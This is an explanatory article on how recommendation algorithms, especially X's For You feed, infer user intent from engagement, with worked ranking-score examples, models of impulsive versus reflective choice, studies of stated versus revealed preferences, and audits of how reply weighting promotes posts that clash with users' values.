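# Bias and misread user intent in recommendation algorithms, and how organisations find them

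## How a recommendation algorithm guesses what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger collection, such as posts, songs, videos, products or adverts. Amazon launched the first widely known one on the web in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Both suggested items that were popular with people who had made the same choices as the customer. Social media companies began to use the technique heavily only in the 2010s. Today recommenders fill TikTok's For You page, YouTube's home page and the For You feed on X (Twitter until 2023). In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traces this history and finds that the big services' recommenders are far more alike than different.

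A recommender has to infer what people want from what they have done. A statistical model uses records of past behaviour to estimate what a given person will do next, and the service treats a likely click or reply as a sign that the person would welcome the item. This is often good enough. When it fails, the inference from behaviour to wants may be wrong, or the data, the model or the treatment of different groups may be systematically skewed. Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the other.

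### From the whole collection to one list

X publishes the code for its For You feed and documents the order in which the system works (X, 2026). When a person opens the app, the system fetches their recent history (what they liked, replied to and shared) and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidates, which are posts that might go into the feed, from the accounts the person follows and from a search across everyone else's posts.

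That search compares lists of numbers. One neural network turns the person's history into a list, a second turns each post into a list of the same length, and the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total means a close match. Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for how funny a post is and one for how informative, the two qualities in a toy example from Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A person at (0.9, 0.2) would get a total of 0.9 with a stand-up clip at (1, 0) and 0.2 with a chemistry lecture at (0, 1). Real lists can have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody labels them or sets their values by hand, because training finds the numbers that best reproduce the behaviour in the data.

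Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. On a large platform, this whole first stage typically leaves a few hundred candidates. It can be rough because its only purpose is to shorten the list for the next step, which is too slow to run on everything.

In that next step, a larger model estimates the probability that this person will take each of fifteen actions on each candidate. The company would mostly welcome eleven of them, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, following the author or pausing on the post, which engineers call dwell. The other four are signs of rejection: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates are based on how people with similar histories behaved towards similar posts. X has removed all the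 hand-written features that used to help, so the model relies almost entirely on past behaviour.

The predictions are not very good for any one person and post. Narayanan puts the chance that someone engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and at a little over 5% on TikTok. The models are useful in the aggregate, because they find posts that suit a large audience or a small one with unusual tastes.

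The system next combines the probabilities into a single ranking score for each post. It lowers the score of further posts by the same author, so that one account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It then sorts the posts by score, keeps the top of the list, and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts before showing any.

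The service logs whether a person responds to a recommendation or scrolls past it, and those logs become training data for later versions of the model. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a feedback loop in which people produce data, the data train a model, and the model's recommendations shape what people do next. The logs are observational rather than experimental data, because people can respond only to what an earlier version of the system showed them. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias. For example, the logs can't show that someone would have loved a song the service never showed them.

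### The ranking score

The core of the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the actions". Suppose a service has two posts to rank and counts only two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Probability of a like (weight 1) | Probability of a reply (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
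| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 |

Post B ranks first, although the person is five times as likely to like post A. The score doesn't depend on the content of the replies, so it would still be 0.52 if everyone who replied to post B did so to complain about it.

The obvious fix is to add negative weights. Suppose the same service adds a weight of −50 for pressing "not interested", and the model predicts a 1% chance of that for post B and a 0.1% chance for post A. Post B's score falls by 0.50 to 0.02 and post A's falls by 0.05 to 0.15, so post A now ranks higher. But this works only to the extent that annoyed people press the button. If someone replies angrily and moves on without pressing it, the reply still counts as ten points for post B.

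The invented weights are close to real ones. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a reading of the source code that X released that August, in which a like counts 0.5, a reply about 5, and copying a post's link to share it about 20. So at X, too, a reply was worth roughly ten likes. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. A trained model produces the probabilities, but the company decides how much each action should count, and changing those weights reorders feeds even when no one's tastes have changed.

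Some services use another quantity instead of this sum. YouTube has ranked videos by expected watch time, the time the model predicts a person will spend on a video, counting an ignored video as zero.

### What the score stands in for

Suppose someone opens a video app to learn one chord change on the guitar. She watches a lesson for three minutes, then spends forty minutes watching clips of musicians quarrelling.

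Her intent, what she was trying to get from the service on that occasion, was the lesson. Her engagement, the actions the service recorded, was two or three clicks and forty-three minutes of watch time. Her revealed preference is what an observer would infer she wants from what she did, and her actions favour quarrels over lessons by more than ten to one. Her stated preference is what she would say she wants if the service asked. She might well say lessons, but what people say they want is also only evidence, and it can be wrong for different reasons, such as a wish to flatter themselves.

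Companies rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every item. They want revenue and contented users who keep coming back, but they have no good way to connect the choice of one post at one moment to any of those goals. Engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. It is also plentiful. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more completed watches.

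Companies know that their proxies are imperfect measures of what people want, and they change them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails, and YouTube switched to watch time. X is now making a similar change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. It is not clear that this brings the score any closer to what people want. X's fifteen predicted actions now include dwell, the time someone spends on a post. The formula Twitter first published in 2023 did not predict dwell, and Narayanan welcomed its absence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, arguing that ranking by such signals promotes trashy posts that people cannot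 help staring at.

Lerman (2026) makes a more general version of that argument in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, which says researchers fail to distinguish between what people do, what they prefer, and what they value. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will favour them even when it works as designed. Lerman proposes a framework and a research agenda but reports no new experiment. Other researchers have modelled the idea mathematically, using people whose impulses are inconsistent with their considered preferences.

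### Misreading and bias

A misreading of intent is a wrong inference from a person's behaviour to what that person wants. It can happen even when every entry in the log is correct. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who opens a recommended video, watches for a while, and realises it is not what they were after. The paper calls this tolerance, meaning that a person carries on with an item after realising they are not interested. The log correctly records a click and some viewing time, and most recommenders count the click as a success.

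To find out whether tolerance was common, researchers surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864. They asked about concrete situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video, to avoid suggesting the label to respondents. The answers repeatedly showed tolerance, along with wasted time and frustration. The researchers then changed the training of a model on a video platform with millions of users, so that it no longer treated such episodes as plain interest, and compared users who got the new version with users who did not. Next-day retention, the share of people who come back the following day, rose by up to 0.67%.

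That gain is small but useful at such a scale. Retention is itself a proxy, since people also come back out of habit, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. The result is telling because the researchers achieved it without correcting the log, changing only how the model interpreted the entries.

Bias is a systematic rather than random error or skew, and it can occur even when the algorithm reads a user's intent correctly. Suppose a viewer wants a bread recipe, and the site has equally good baking videos by men and by women. Past viewers clicked slightly more often on the men's videos, so the recommender ranks those a little higher. They then collect more views, and the next model is trained on those views. The viewer still gets a good recipe, but the women lose their audience.

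This is a group disparity, a difference in what a recommender shows to or does for different groups of people. Narayanan warns in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that algorithms may amplify viewers' prejudices about who is posting in much this way, and that a 10% advantage in engagement might compound into a hundredfold difference in reach. This can happen even if a company holds no data on gender or race. Some years ago Netflix users complained that the service seemed to pick thumbnails by race, for instance by showing Black users a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask for anyone's race. The complaint and the reply could both be true, because viewing histories differ enough between groups for a model to reconstruct something close to race without anyone intending it.

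Chen and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers in this field and found the meaning of "bias" vague and often inconsistent. Their own list of seven kinds includes selection bias, which arises because people choose which items to rate. It also includes inductive bias, which is not a fault but the set of assumptions that engineers deliberately build into a model so that it can handle new cases. Because the word covers such different things, it matters to specify each time whether the skew is in the data, the model, or the way the system treats groups.

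In live systems, misreading and bias overlap. Suppose a person engages with the first, third and sixth posts in a feed of ten. Those choices partly reflect taste, but people also pay more attention to posts near the top. If the model treats the effect of position as taste, a skew in the data has produced a misreading. Bias and misreading are still worth distinguishing because the remedies differ. Shuffling the order for some users would separate the effect of position from taste, but it would not show that someone disliked a video she sat through. Asking her would help with that, but it would not reveal that women's baking videos rank lower than men's.

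### Who looks for these faults

Ideally, the search for bias and misread intent begins with risk mapping, which is working out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could do harm before anyone measures or fixes anything. Product teams, who build and run the recommender, can see the most. Their standard tool is the A/B test, in which a random group of users gets a change and the team compares their behaviour with that of a control group. The team can see within days whether people click more or open the app more often. The test is poor at catching harm that takes months to build up, and nearly useless for detecting harm to society at large, because that harm reaches the control group too. Researchers inside the company have the same behaviour logs as the product teams, and can fill gaps in them by surveying users and comparing their answers with their behaviour.

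Outside auditors, mostly academics and journalists, begin with what appears on the screen. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that platforms hide nearly everything else about their feeds from the public. When Twitter released code in 2023, it left out the trained models and the user data for privacy reasons. The code showed that the scores of paying subscribers' posts were multiplied by two to four. As Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, that does not mean the posts reached two to four times as many people, and only Twitter could have measured the real effect. In May 2026 the company, now called X, released a miniature trained model that anyone can run. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that in August X opened its core ranking and filtering code, with the stated aim of letting outsiders audit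 it. It also gave people who had posted at least ten times in the past month a file showing how the ranking had treated their posts. Auditors can now check much of the arithmetic, but not how the live system and its users affect each other over time.

Regulators can demand information that a company would not volunteer. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and to submit to independent audits. But regulators seldom run the system themselves. Much of what they see is a company's own description of its recommender and an auditor's opinion of that description.

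## Why behaviour can mislead a recommender

A company that disclosed everything about its feed and wanted only to make its users happy could still build a feed that people regret using. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically how this can happen. Because critics of engagement ranking often blame the profit motive, the model leaves it out. The platform in the model tries to maximise each user's utility, meaning how much good something does a person in that person's own judgement. But it can observe only engagement, and it assumes that people do what they want to do.

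### An impulsive side and a reflective side

The user in the model scrolls through a stream of items, and two systems share control of her choices. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while system 2 is reflective and thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may take over once she does.

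Three numbers describe the content, and the platform can't see any of them:

- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks system 1.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants another.
- v, the value, is the average benefit system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.

A fourth number, W, is the value the user would get by spending the time an item takes on something else. Each item she wants gives her an average net gain of v − W, and each item she sits through after losing interest is a net loss of W.

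A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, which comes to five if q is 0.8. After that she would like to leave, but she stays for as long as the items keep hooking system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding up the two phases gives

expected engagement (items per session) = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

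If the second expression is negative, system 2 never opens the app, so engagement and utility are both zero. Unwanted items increase engagement but reduce utility, and the platform sees only the total number of items. When p is zero, there are no unwanted items, so a longer session normally means a happier user. This is why engagement looks like a reasonable thing to maximise.

Some invented numbers show how the two can part. Let v be 2 and W be 1 throughout.

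| Content | p | q | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Feed that stays interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Feed that is harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine, so they would score equally well in an A/B test that measured session length. But one raises the user's utility from 4 to 7, while the other cuts it to 1.

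If the platform keeps raising p, sessions peak at ten items when p reaches 5/6. Her utility is then zero, and with any further increase she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only p changes. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, much as some heavy users of social media suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

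Moreishness is not always bad, though. Jokes might make a science video both harder to leave and more worth watching. If q is 0.8 and v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, utility grows until p is about 0.55 and then falls. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.94, when no utility is left.

### When engagement is a good guide

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues compare the content that maximises engagement with the content that would maximise utility, out of everything the platform could show. Their first theorem is that if the two conflict, the engagement-maximising content must either be more moreish than the utility-maximising content, or have a longer span and a lower value.

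A longer span combined with lower value amounts to padding, which can keep people watching even if they have no impulsive side. Suppose someone wants to learn a guitar chord, with p at zero and W at 1. A short course with q at 0.5 and v at 5 keeps her watching for two videos and gives her a utility of 8. A padded course with q at 0.9 and v at 1.5 keeps her watching for ten videos and gives her a utility of 5. The platform misreads her despite her perfect self-control, because it treats the time she needed as a measure of how much she gained.

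The second theorem describes when maximising engagement nearly succeeds. Two conditions have to hold: no content has a moreishness above some small number α, and the value of all content lies within a small distance β of some typical value v₀. The user's utility under engagement ranking is then at least

best possible utility − 2β × (items per session with the best content) − α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α is 0.05, β is 0.1 and v₀ is 2, and the best content would give ten-item sessions worth 10 in total, engagement ranking reduces that total by at most 2.1. Nearly all of the possible loss comes from the differences in value, which are small but recur with every item. But a platform can't confirm either condition from session lengths, because it can't observe p or v.

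The paper illustrates these conditions by comparing salad with chips. If a party guest empties a bowl of chips, the host can't tell from that alone whether to refill it. The guest may have loved them, or she may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away before she eats any more. With salad, the host can safely go by how much she eats. Content that meets the two conditions is like salad, and highly moreish content is like chips. It would be a mistake to distrust all engagement or ban everything moreish, since a good party can have some chips, but the host needs to know which food the guest is eating. A recommender has a harder task than the host because it chooses from an enormous and changing supply of content, and because its search for whatever people consume most amounts to engineering content that is harder to stop consuming.

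### Testing the argument

Without the algebra, the argument is short:

1. People sometimes act against their considered wishes.
2. Platforms observe only what people do.
3. So more data of the same kind will not remove the error.

There is good evidence that people act against their own wishes. *Recommended Selves* (2026), by the philosopher Étienne Brown, cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to do it, 78% set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. That is hard to explain if people were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted. Most of the screen time remained, although some of it may have been unwanted too.

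However, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. The researchers measured the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay. Economists usually estimate this from people's choices, so the result relies on the disputed assumption that choices reveal what people value. Still, a recommender that predicts choices probably helps some people, and the model doesn't imply otherwise.

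Platforms observe mostly, though not only, what people do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reports that most recommenders optimise some form of engagement at their core but also use many other signals. A typical score might subtract points for posts that a classifier labels as clickbait or low-quality news, however the user is likely to respond to them. Many platforms also run satisfaction surveys, but the answers are too scarce to guide every ranking decision directly. A clickbait label is someone else's judgement, and signals like these help only to the extent that they track what a particular user would endorse.

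Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a mathematical argument that even an observer who knows everything a person would do in every situation can't work out from this what the person wants. A guest who eats the chips may want chips and be good at getting them. She may want to avoid chips and be reliably bad at it, or want nothing in particular and eat by reflex. Each account fits her behaviour perfectly. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because these crude accounts are at least as simple as a realistic description of a person with ordinary weaknesses. The observer has to add an assumption about how people's wants turn into actions, and more data about behaviour can't supply it.

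This result applies to an observer who assumes nothing, and nobody is really in that position. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share the necessary assumptions. A platform can use some of these assumptions, such as that opening an app is usually more deliberate than staying in it. Suppose a second user of the feeds in the table has time worth 1.5 per item instead of 1. The original feed gives her a utility of 1, and the feed that stays interesting for longer gives her 2.5. The feed that is harder to put down would give her −3.5, so she leaves. A platform that counted its users as well as their minutes could therefore tell the two changes apart.

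The recommender in *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats the probability that people will come back as evidence of utility. It did better than engagement ranking, but only on synthetic data, and habit or a video sent by a friend can also bring people back. Kleinberg and colleagues propose inserting a suggested break into the feed as another test. Users who are still interested will scroll past it, while those who were merely hooked get a chance to leave.

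So a narrower version of the argument holds. More records of session length will not correct the error. If Lerman is right that fast reactions dominate high-volume logs, those records may only make the model more confident in the error. Records of a different kind of behaviour might help, but only if someone is willing to assume which acts are deliberate.

Users could also try to correct the recommender by refusing what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the idea of the two-sided user to examine when this works. One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she listens to ten of the singer's songs at a time but only four calm ones, an engagement-maximising recommender will play the singer unless the listener refuses those songs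 more than 60% of the time. By refusing them, she gives up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later.

Shirali proves that users who plan ahead beyond a critical horizon can align the recommender with their interests, while users who don't end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, which makes "train your own feed" poor advice for many people. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that only expresses disinterest, can shorten it considerably.

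### Young adults and the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 did with what they said they wanted. In a survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they usually would. The posts ranged from fact-checks, science and mainstream news to conspiracy theories and content from hyper-partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed.

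Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. One participant described liking a conspiracy theory post once and then getting a flood of similar ones.

In interviews of about an hour, each participant chose one of three imaginary young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built an ideal news feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers then showed participants the posts ranked by how much engagement the originals had received. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than random orderings did. Compared with the engagement ranking, their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and were about as politically mixed, which is some evidence against the worry that people would choose an echo chamber if they could have the feed they asked for.

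Most participants found the feeds they built more satisfying than the engagement-ranked version, which one called a "war zone". But four of the 20 built feeds close to that version. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which outlets were reliable.

The study can't show how common the gap is. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it rather than prove it exists. It was also easy to count as having a gap. Participants only had to engage with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or none, and ten coins spread over eight posts always leave at least three with one coin or none. The engagement-ranked feed was not personalised, so it probably suited each participant less well than a real feed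 would. Tests on live feeds, such as Twitter's, avoid that problem.

It is also unclear whether the feed-building exercise measured what participants want to read themselves, because they were choosing for an 18-year-old stranger. The researchers designed it that way to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. But participants may have chosen what they thought the stranger ought to read.

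### Which preferences count

Social desirability bias is one reason to doubt that stated preferences are any better than revealed ones, and another is that some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Even sincere and settled preferences can lead to poor recommendations. One of the three researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

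Anwar and colleagues respond by using both choices and ratings. They score each item on enrichment, which is what the user gets out of it, and temptation, which is its pull in the moment. Both qualities affect choices and ratings, but the researchers assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose the film scores 9 for enrichment and 1 for temptation, and a sitcom on another service scores 4 and 8. A person who puts 30% of the weight on enrichment when choosing, and the rest on temptation, will score the film at 3.4 and the sitcom at 6.8, and watch the sitcom. If the weight on enrichment rises to 80% when rating, the same person will give the film 7.4 and the sitcom 4.8.

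Recommending the film would achieve nothing, since the person would watch the sitcom instead. A documentary that scored 7 on both qualities would narrowly beat the sitcom and leave the person better off. The researchers' recommender looks for items like the documentary. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, it did better than systems that relied on choices alone or recommended only the most enriching items. It depends on the assumption about ratings, which is plausible but is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be established from behaviour.

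A deeper objection is that all of this favours the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. But someone who spends forty minutes laughing at musicians quarrelling has enjoyed that time, and it is not obvious that her wish to be a person who practises the guitar should count for more. A company that overruled her choices because of that wish would be acting paternalistically.

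One reply to the charge of paternalism is that engagement ranking is not neutral either, since it treats every impulse as a preference. A better reply is that people often take the reflective side themselves, as the participants who limited their own phone use did, and helping someone keep to a limit she has set is not paternalism. This second reply applies only when the person has asked for help. Anwar and colleagues consider a student who is putting off studying for an important exam, and conclude that the most enriching recommendations would be dull ones or none at all. Providing these is fine if the student requested them, but seems paternalistic if the company decided to do so unasked. Even asking users what they want carries some risk, because Kim and colleagues point out that sliders for qualities such as trustworthiness may nudge people towards their designers' values.

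Brown offers a philosophical reason to side with the reflective self. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are what we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, which are what we endorse wanting on reflection. An addict who hates being addicted acts on a desire he does not want to have, and in that sense fails to be himself. Brown argues that recommenders put people in the same position by design, because the signals they rely on contain little information about second-order desires.

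Brown lists six reasons why a viewer might skip one video and let another play for twelve seconds, all of which would produce the same log. The viewer may like videos such as the second one and want more. It may have caught her eye even though she had no preference between the two, would rather have seen more like the one she skipped, or thought both were a waste of time. She may have hate-watched it. Or she may not have watched it at all, because her spouse was talking to her.

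The example shows that a single view proves very little, but a person's record over months might make some of these explanations much likelier than others. How well the signals track what people endorse also depends on the content, and they might do quite well for content like salad. Brown's claim is strongest for short, eye-catching videos, where watching for a few seconds is hardly a decision.

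Brown also recognises that people's behaviour can reveal something about them before they are aware of it themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". A recommender that gave her only what she asked for would probably never have shown her these.

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from their feeds. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London, who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and pulls away from her family. Brown therefore wants recommenders to offer explanations as well as controls. The explanations would have to be specific, because "People like you watched this" would not help Farah unless it was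 also clear that "like you" meant "living nearby".

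## X's For You feed: angry replies read as interest

People reply to posts they hate as well as posts they like, so a reply is an unreliable sign of what someone wants, even though it takes more effort than letting a video run for twelve seconds. X's ranking score treats angry replies like any others. Three outside audits found that the For You feed shows people more hostile or less congenial posts than they would otherwise see, and one of them attributes much of this to replies.

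All three compare For You with X's Following feed, which at the time of the audits showed the latest posts from the accounts a person followed. Auditors could collect both feeds from one account and measure the difference.

### The values that the feed promotes

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether the feed promotes posts that fit people's values. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey about what matters to them in life and installed a browser extension that collected posts from both feeds.

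The survey is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts 19 basic values into clusters. Conservation includes tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. Self-transcendence includes caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The remaining values fall under openness to change and self-enhancement. The researchers trained a language model on human ratings and used it to judge which values each post expressed.

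The researchers then looked at posts from the accounts each person followed and estimated how the values in a post affected its chance of promotion to For You. Conservation raised that chance most (coefficient 0.133), and openness to change raised it a little (0.034). Self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054) lowered it.

To compare these results with what people said they valued, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings of the same items match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n items without ties,

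ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, rules, and the feed promotes them in the order tradition, rules, caring, nature. Each value is two places off, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

| Average correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
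| What For You promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What For You promotes (replication) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What they think For You promotes | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| What they like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What they repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What they reply to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that suited them, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that suited them less. The average correlation between its choices and people's values was −0.150 across participants. That would be too weak to notice in one person's feed, and participants thought the promoted posts suited them slightly.

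The gap between the parties appeared again in a preregistered replication, but the fit for Republicans was slightly positive. The conclusion that the feed suited Democrats worse than Republicans is therefore safer than the conclusion that it worked against everyone. In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a general-audience article in Fast Company Middle East, the researchers say that the promoted content is more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero that its sign changed in the replication.

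### Whether replies are to blame

The extension also recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. Their likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends her, the model learns that she replies to posts like it, and the feed shows her more of them.

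This explanation is plausible, but little data supports it. The researchers could analyse only 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They acknowledge that the explanation still needs a causal test with a larger sample. Publicity for the study has been less careful. The Fast Company Middle East article calls X's weighting of replies "the smoking gun". Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which made up nearly all the recorded engagement, showed the opposite pattern.

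The party gap could also have arisen without any replies. The correlations appear to compare each person's values with what the feed promotes across the whole sample, not with what it promotes to that person. If X's ranking favours posts about tradition and rules in everyone's feed, it will be a worse match for people who give those values low priority, whether or not they argue with anyone. It might favour such posts because they are popular. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement from all users matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. In that case the feed would be showing Democrats what is popular on X, rather than treating their angry replies as interest.

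X could test the reply theory by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and seeing whether their feeds changed. Outsiders can't do that. In the nearest experiment, in 2023, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, people who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports that the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. The feed can evidently change people's opinions, but the experiment didn't isolate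 the effect of replies.

### What a reply is worth

The effect of a few replies on a feed depends on how much weight the algorithm gives them. According to a reading by the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen, included in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the weights Twitter first published in 2023 made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. The company soon revised the file, and in the later version a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 27 times as much. PiunikaWeb (2026) presented these figures as news when X released new code in January 2026, but PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* points out that the January release left out the weights.

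Epstein and colleagues also cite the 27-fold figure, but they collected their feeds more than a year after Twitter published it. Platforms often change their weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the 2023 release, so the ratio may have changed by then.

The ratio had fallen to ten to one in the weights X published on 13 August 2026, four days before the study came out (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code, explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to actions already taken, and that a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect on the score. It warns against a common misreading of such ratios, which led some people to conclude from the −234 weight on a report that one report cancels out 468 likes.

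As a rough estimate, if the model predicted replies as often as Epstein and colleagues observed them, and every other action were a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the score at the 2023 weights. Out of 100 actions, 6.8 replies at a weight of 13.5 would contribute 91.8 points, and 93.2 likes at 0.5 would contribute 46.6. At the August 2026 weight of 5, replies would contribute 34 points, or about 42% of the total, despite being only 6.8% of actions.

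X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke people into responding), and that the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. This is better evidence for the feedback loop than 65 replies, because product managers can see internal data that outsiders can't. Bier also said the problem was largely over. The previous month, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

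Bier gave no data to support this, and the change in the published code is smaller. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 if the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is not itself a reply or a repost. This makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. The change doesn't lower ragebait's score, so ragebait falls only relative to posts that get the increase.

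Suppose a viewer has a 4% chance of replying to a stranger's inflammatory post and a 2% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo, and no other actions count. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so the inflammatory post scores 5 × 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.15. Before the bonus, the photo scored 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 and ranked second. With the bonus, it scores 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 and ranks first. A viewer with few friends on X would see little benefit. Likely angry replies still earn the ordinary points for a politician whom the viewer follows but who doesn't follow back, and they now earn four times as many for an argumentative friend.

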